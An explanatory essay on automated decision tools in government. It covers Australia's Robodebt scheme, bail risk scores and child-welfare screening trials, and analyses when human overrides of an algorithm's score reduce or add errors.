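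The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each. SBS reports that the Federal Court found income averaging unlawful in 2019 and that many of the debts were completely false. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* adds that the scheme was linked to several suicides.

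The government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, in August 2022. Its final report in July 2023 found the scheme "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In the preface, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" (reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

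An official who averaged one claimant's income by hand would have made the same mistake. Automation made it easy to repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times, always against the same kind of person.

### Are consistent errors easier to repair?

Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that many algorithms in criminal justice have done harm, but they blame "shoddy construction" rather than the technology. Designers predict the wrong outcome, ignore other aims of the decision or fail to allow for missing data. The agencies that buy the software often cannot judge its quality, and no rule requires a trial before use, as there is for new medicines. Robodebt fits this account because the fault lay in a human decision to average each person's income.

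They also argue that, "when regulated well", algorithms have problems that are easier to diagnose and fix than those of human psychology. An auditor can run a program on a thousand test cases, change one fact and run it again. Discovering bias in human recruiters takes elaborate experiments with fictitious applications, and Ludwig and Mullainathan note that little has changed in the two decades since such experiments revealed it. Hedden and Raghavan see a similar advantage in monoculture, since discrimination is easier to trace if one algorithm determines who gets hired than if the result depends on many algorithms and the order in which firms hire.

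When companies run separate systems, each company usually cannot see whom its competitors fail, and it has little reason to find out. Toups and colleagues found that when one of the commercial services they studied improved, only 10 per cent of its newly correct answers were on cases that both its rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27 per cent of those it could have corrected. One update to Amazon's text-analysis service corrected 78 cases that all three services had been getting wrong, but it introduced errors on 78 others that the rivals also got wrong.

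Ludwig and Mullainathan give a New York City bail tool as an example of a repair. The old tool recommended release for 32 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of White ones, and its scores showed signs of racial error. A new tool that they helped to build recommended release for 83.9 per cent of Black defendants and 83.5 per cent of White ones. The rise for both groups came partly from new thresholds that the city set, but the racial gap in recommendations almost disappeared. The city had used the old tool since 2003 and did not replace it until November 2019.

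Robodebt's error was much easier to find. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, less than 18 months after the scheme began. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several oversight agencies held inquiries and that a tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging. Yet the government kept raising debts solely on averaged income for nearly three more years, until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

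In both cases the repair was simple once someone decided to make it, which supports Ludwig and Mullainathan's argument. The same was true of the health-cost algorithm, where a new label removed most of the measured bias. But both cases also show that an easily corrected error can last for years, and the algorithm does harm until someone replaces it. Suppose an agency's staff make 1,000 wrong decisions a year, and a new algorithm makes 2,000 a year until its designers repair it and 200 a year afterwards. If the repair takes one year, the algorithm makes up for its extra errors 15 months after the repair. If the repair takes four years, the algorithm doesn't make up for them until nine years after launch, and the people who benefit by then are mostly not the ones it harmed.

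The length of the delay depends on whether anyone outside the agency can inspect the system and force a change. Australian claimants could challenge their own debts, but a ruling in one case did not stop the scheme from sending more letters. One of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations, The Standard reports, was to set up a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making.

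## Can human overrides correct the proxy without bringing back the noise?

An agency that must wait years for a better algorithm can still let its staff reject scores that look wrong. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. In court, the judge makes the final decision whatever the score. *Man and machine* explains that an algorithm that predicts better than judges may not improve their decisions, because they may ignore its advice or follow it in the wrong cases. The review finds that judges override often and that there is little evidence on when this helps.

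### What a useful override needs

An override can correct an error only if the person making it knows something about the target that the algorithm doesn't. This may be a fact missing from the files, such as a patient's trouble with stairs, or an understanding of what the files mean. For example, a nurse may know that low medical bills don't indicate good health in someone who lives two hours from the hospital. The person must also act on this knowledge more reliably than they react to irrelevant details, such as the patient's manner.

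Suppose a nurse at the clinic replaces the algorithm's score with her own rating whenever the two differ. Her noise has a variance of 100. The score's errors have a variance of 36 from missing information and g² from the proxy gap. Leaving aside her 2-point bias, the share of their disagreement that comes from the score's errors is

(36 + g²) / (136 + g²).

Her overrides improve on the score only when this share is above 50 per cent, which requires a gap of more than 8 points. When the gap is 3 points, the share is 31 per cent, so her corrections are mostly her own noise. When the gap is 9 points, the share is 54 per cent, and overriding lowers the error only from 117 to 104.

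Moving the score halfway towards the nurse's rating works much better. Because the errors in the score and the rating are independent, their average has an error of (45 + 104)/4 = 37 when g is 3 and (117 + 104)/4 = 55 when g is 9. Both figures are lower than the error of either alone, and the clinic doesn't need to know the gap to benefit. The nurse must write down her rating before she sees the score, or she may drift towards it. Averaging still leaves half the proxy gap in place.

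### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges have to choose between release and jail, so they seldom average their own prediction with an algorithm's. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied these choices in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk score. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Release rates fell sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, so the judges were paying attention to the recommendation. But they often overrode it, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

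A judge might override the algorithm simply because she is willing to release more defendants than its cut-off allows. To control for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If she releases 80 of 100 defendants, she is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80 with the lowest scores. Any difference in misconduct then comes from which defendants she releases.

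She will have jailed some of those 80, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. The researchers estimated this from other judges, who see similar defendants because the court assigns cases more or less at random. Suppose that, within this low-scoring group, judges who release 80 per cent see misconduct from 12 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see it from 13 per cent. Extending that trend to 100 per cent suggests a misconduct rate of 14 per cent if a judge released the whole group. If the first judge's rate is 16 per cent, her overrides have added 2 percentage points. The researchers found similar results when they extended the trend in several other ways.

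The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by deciding at random. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90 per cent finding in the journal version, published in 2025.

The successful judges had no more experience than the others, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way. To find out what else they used, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts, as in judgemental bootstrapping. The less successful judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, which is the usual result. The successful judges did better than theirs, so their departures from the model's predictions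 contained more information than noise.

Some of the weak judges' noise came from their reactions to other cases. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct. In a survey, the weak judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the strong judges gave more to mental health, drug problems and money.

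All these results define success as less recorded misconduct, which is also what the algorithm predicts. They therefore show how well judges make up for missing information, but not whether judges correct a proxy gap. Uneven policing may distort the arrest figures, but it probably does not explain why most judges did badly, because the results were similar for missed court dates alone.

### A trial in which the judge did better

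*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decided whether to demand cash bail or release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge saw in a random subset of cases.

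The researchers counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who then misbehaves, and demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but

needless bail = everyone who would behave well − those released who do behave well.

Random assignment makes the first number on the right the same, on average, with and without the PSA, so it cancels out when the two groups are compared. Suppose that in one group of 1,000 the judge alone releases 600 people who behave well and 100 who don't, and that in another group of 1,000 the judge with the PSA releases 615 and 105. The PSA has then added 5 errors of the first kind and removed 15 of the second, which makes 10 fewer errors overall.

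In the actual trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases without seeing it and in 75.5 per cent after seeing it, but the error rate did not change.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, but the records limit how well it could have done. In the cases without a recommendation, it would have demanded bail from 195 people whom the judge released, and released 89 from whom the judge demanded bail. The records show how the 195 behaved, and if fewer than 53 of them misbehaved, the PSA would make more errors than the judge even if all 89 would have behaved. Using a more refined method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge for missed court dates and for violent crime. Most of its extra errors were needless demands for bail. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

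This conflicts with the findings on overrides less directly than it seems to. The PSA recommended bail in 36.5 per cent of those cases and the judge demanded it in 25.2 per cent, whereas Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did. A score can rank defendants well and still produce poor recommendations if its cut-off is too strict. The Dane County result also counts a needless demand for bail as equal to a missed violent crime, and a county that weighed them differently might prefer the PSA. The trial measured the same outcomes that the PSA predicts, so, like the study of overrides, it does not test the proxy.

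### Outcomes the tool was not trained on

To test whether people correct a proxy, researchers need an outcome closer to the target than the label is. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide each morning which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal into foster care within two years. Removal is an imperfect proxy for harm because it depends partly on what the agency decides. As a closer measure of harm, Grimon and Mills used hospital records that the tool's developers did not have.

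The trial covered 4,681 children. Those whose teams could see the score went on to have 21 per cent fewer injury admissions, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 in the control group. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, and the corresponding probability was just under 5 per cent. The evidence of a benefit is fairly good but not overwhelming. When a technical problem hid the score from a team that should have had it, the children did no better than those in the control group.

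The teams achieved this by choosing differently among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families or favour children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, up from 6 per cent, and the children the teams chose not to investigate had fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards. The tool summarised a family's history but had no data on the current allegation, and the workers knew this. Their notes suggest that with the history already summarised, they paid more attention to who had custody and what had changed.

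So the workers did better on the target without following the proxy more closely. It is less certain that they beat the algorithm. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the workers with the tool. The agency would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign of a larger fall in harm to them. The trial involved about 170 workers, while Grimon and Mills point out that the Dane County experiment evaluated only one judge, who may have belonged to the skilled minority.

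*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors received a risk score with the usual case records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

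LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate* describes the county's tool as predicting whether a child will be placed outside the home within a year. If the trial used the same label, the rise in placements is no evidence that the tool found the right children. When supervisors place children because of their high scores, they make the predictions come true, and a model retrained on those placements would look even more accurate.

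The fall in later reports is a better test because a report is a different event from a placement, but it is also a weak measure of harm. Reports may fall simply because a child in foster care has left the household that people were reporting. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the human services department of Allegheny County, also in Pennsylvania, explains that its tool stopped predicting repeat reports because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse. In the Colorado trial, repeat reports fell by only 5 per cent, a change that chance could easily explain, even though hospital visits linked to harm declined. The Colorado trial is therefore better evidence than the other trial on whether people can use a proxy score to serve the target.

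### A software fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's experience shows what workers do when a score is wrong for a known reason. Its tool, introduced in August 2016, also scored families from 1 to 20. If a child's placement risk was 18 or more, the tool flagged the case, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. The county later discovered that the software had been reading some entries in the records as zero, so workers had seen wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) recalculated the scores for 10,946 referrals and compared them with the scores workers saw.

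The workers took the tool seriously. Among cases that deserved a flag, the share they investigated rose from 65 per cent before the tool to 77 per cent with it, while among other cases it fell from 61 to 49 per cent. But they did not follow the score blindly. When the fault had removed a flag that a case deserved, they were just as likely to investigate as when the flag was shown. And when the score shown was too low, they investigated more often than they did for correctly scored cases with the same true risk score.

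Fogliato and colleagues warn that the fault did not affect families at random. Families whose scores were too low seem to have been at higher risk than even their corrected scores showed, since the county more often offered them services after an investigation. The workers may have been reacting to that risk rather than to the mistake. Either way, they were using information beyond the displayed score. They did less well with unnecessary flags, investigating those cases more often than similar unflagged ones, but there were only 41 such cases.

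The fault was also fairly easy to work around. Only 10 per cent of cases were off by more than 5 points, and workers could still read the correct records and hear the allegation. A worker who saw three earlier investigations in the file and a low score on the screen had reason to distrust the score. With a proxy gap, people see no such mismatch, because the inputs and the arithmetic are both right. In the health-cost study, doctors could see their patients' illnesses but corrected only about a tenth of the shortfall in selecting the sickest.

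Overrides in Allegheny also preserved some differences between workers. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to order an investigation, even for cases with similar scores and other characteristics. This is level noise, unless the senior workers got harder cases in some way the data did not record.

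### When to trust an informed but imperfect person

Economists call this choice the *delegation problem*. An organisation must decide how much freedom to give someone who knows more than it does but wants something slightly different. Suppose the nurse's private information about a patient justifies moving the score by anything from −10 to +10 points, with every value equally likely. Suppose also that her judgement has no noise, but she always adds 4 points too many because she likes to help her own patients.

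If the clinic forbids overrides, it loses her information and the mean squared error is 20²/12, or about 33. If it gives her complete freedom, the error is 4² = 16. The best simple rule lets her lower a score by any amount but raise it by at most 6 points. She hits this limit whenever the right adjustment is above 2. In those cases the right adjustment averages 6, so the limit is correct on average, and the overall error falls to about 12.

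The more her aims differ from the clinic's, the lower the limit should be. If she added 10 points too many, the clinic should not let her raise any scores, and her overrides would be worth nothing. A limit works well against bias in a known direction, but the remedy for noise is to count only part of each adjustment, as in the halfway rule.

This calculation assumes that the algorithm's score is a fair starting point. If the proxy gap is 9, a distant patient's score is 9 points too low before the nurse adds her information, and the right adjustment runs from −1 to +19. The 6-point limit would then block most of the correction and raise the error for these patients from 16 to about 40. Forbidding overrides would raise it to about 114. A flawed proxy is therefore a reason to allow more discretion, provided that the person does not share its flaw. A nurse who also took few hospital visits as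 a sign of good health would repeat the algorithm's mistake.

### Advice, limited override or referral

Organisations mostly use one of three designs. With *advice*, the person sees the score and decides freely, as in Colorado and Dane County. With *limited override*, the score sets the default and the person may reverse only some decisions, or needs permission to reverse them, as with Allegheny's flags. With *referral*, the algorithm decides the clear cases and sends the rest to a person.

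The table applies all three to the clinic. It assumes equal numbers of distant and nearby patients, half with a need of 50 and half with a need of 60, and a cut-off of 55. The last column covers only the patients with a need of 60, who should all get a place.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions, gap of 3 | Wrong decisions, gap of 9 | Places for distant and nearby patients in need, gap of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
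| Algorithm alone | 23% | 38% | 25% and 99% |
| Nurse alone | 31% | 31% | 76% and 76% |
| Advice (nurse averages the score with her own rating) | 21% | 26% | 60% and 96% |
| Limited override (nurse may reverse refusals only) | 29% | 35% | 82% and 100% |
| Referral (nurse decides if the score is 45 to 65) | 25% | 25% | 64% and 94% |

When the gap is large, referral and well-used advice both remove about a third of the algorithm's wrong decisions. When the gap is small, referral does slightly worse than the algorithm alone, because the nurse's noise in borderline cases adds more errors than her knowledge removes. Reversing refusals does the most for distant patients in need, but it also lets in many people who don't qualify, so the clinic would run out of places.

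The advice row is the best case. A nurse who ignored the score would be in the second row, and one who always obeyed it would be in the first. *Man and machine* concludes that advice has so far had modest effects at most on decisions about bail and sentencing. The wording of the advice can matter, though. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient bail decisions rose by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases when the algorithm recommended leniency. One explanation consistent with the results is that following a recommendation is less risky for judges, who can point to it if something goes wrong. If so, a score alone leaves people more room to use private information than an instruction does.

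Requiring permission discourages careless overrides, but it may discourage good ones too. In the Colorado trial, among children who had the top score of 20 but whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams lacked the tool and only 0.1 above when they had it. This suggests that a stricter rule forcing an investigation at 20 might have protected many children when the teams lacked the tool, but would have added little once they had it. The result comes from a small group and could be due to chance.

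Referral saves the most staff time, but the proxy determines which cases people see. In Northampton, according to the LehighValleyNews.com report, a supervisor had to approve every decision not to investigate, but did not have to read the file if the score was 8 or lower. A child whose records understated the danger could therefore miss the review meant to catch such mistakes. The clinic has the same weakness. With a gap of 9, about 83 per cent of distant patients with a need of 60 reach a nurse, but with a gap of 20 only about 20 per cent would.

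Computer scientists have developed a more flexible kind of referral called *learning to defer*, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe in an earlier paper on the Allegheny fault. The algorithm compares its own accuracy with the person's and hands over the cases that the person is likely to judge better. But if the designers measure accuracy against a proxy, it will hand over the cases in which the person is likely to predict the proxy better. An agency that let only its most accurate judges override a score would face the same problem, because it would be choosing the judges who best predict a proxy such as arrests.

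A clinic can avoid part of this by sending nurses a random sample of all patients, including those with very low scores. It can also learn from the nurses' overrides without applying each one. With a gap of 9, the nurses' ratings would average 11 points above the scores for distant patients and 7 points below them for nearby patients. Ratings of 100 patients in each group would be enough to show this 18-point difference clearly, because the nurses' noise would largely average out and their shared 2-point bias would cancel. The clinic could then correct everyone's score by the same rule. But if the nurses shared the algorithm's mistake about distant patients, their ratings would not show this difference, and the clinic could find the mistake only by thoroughly examining some of those patients.
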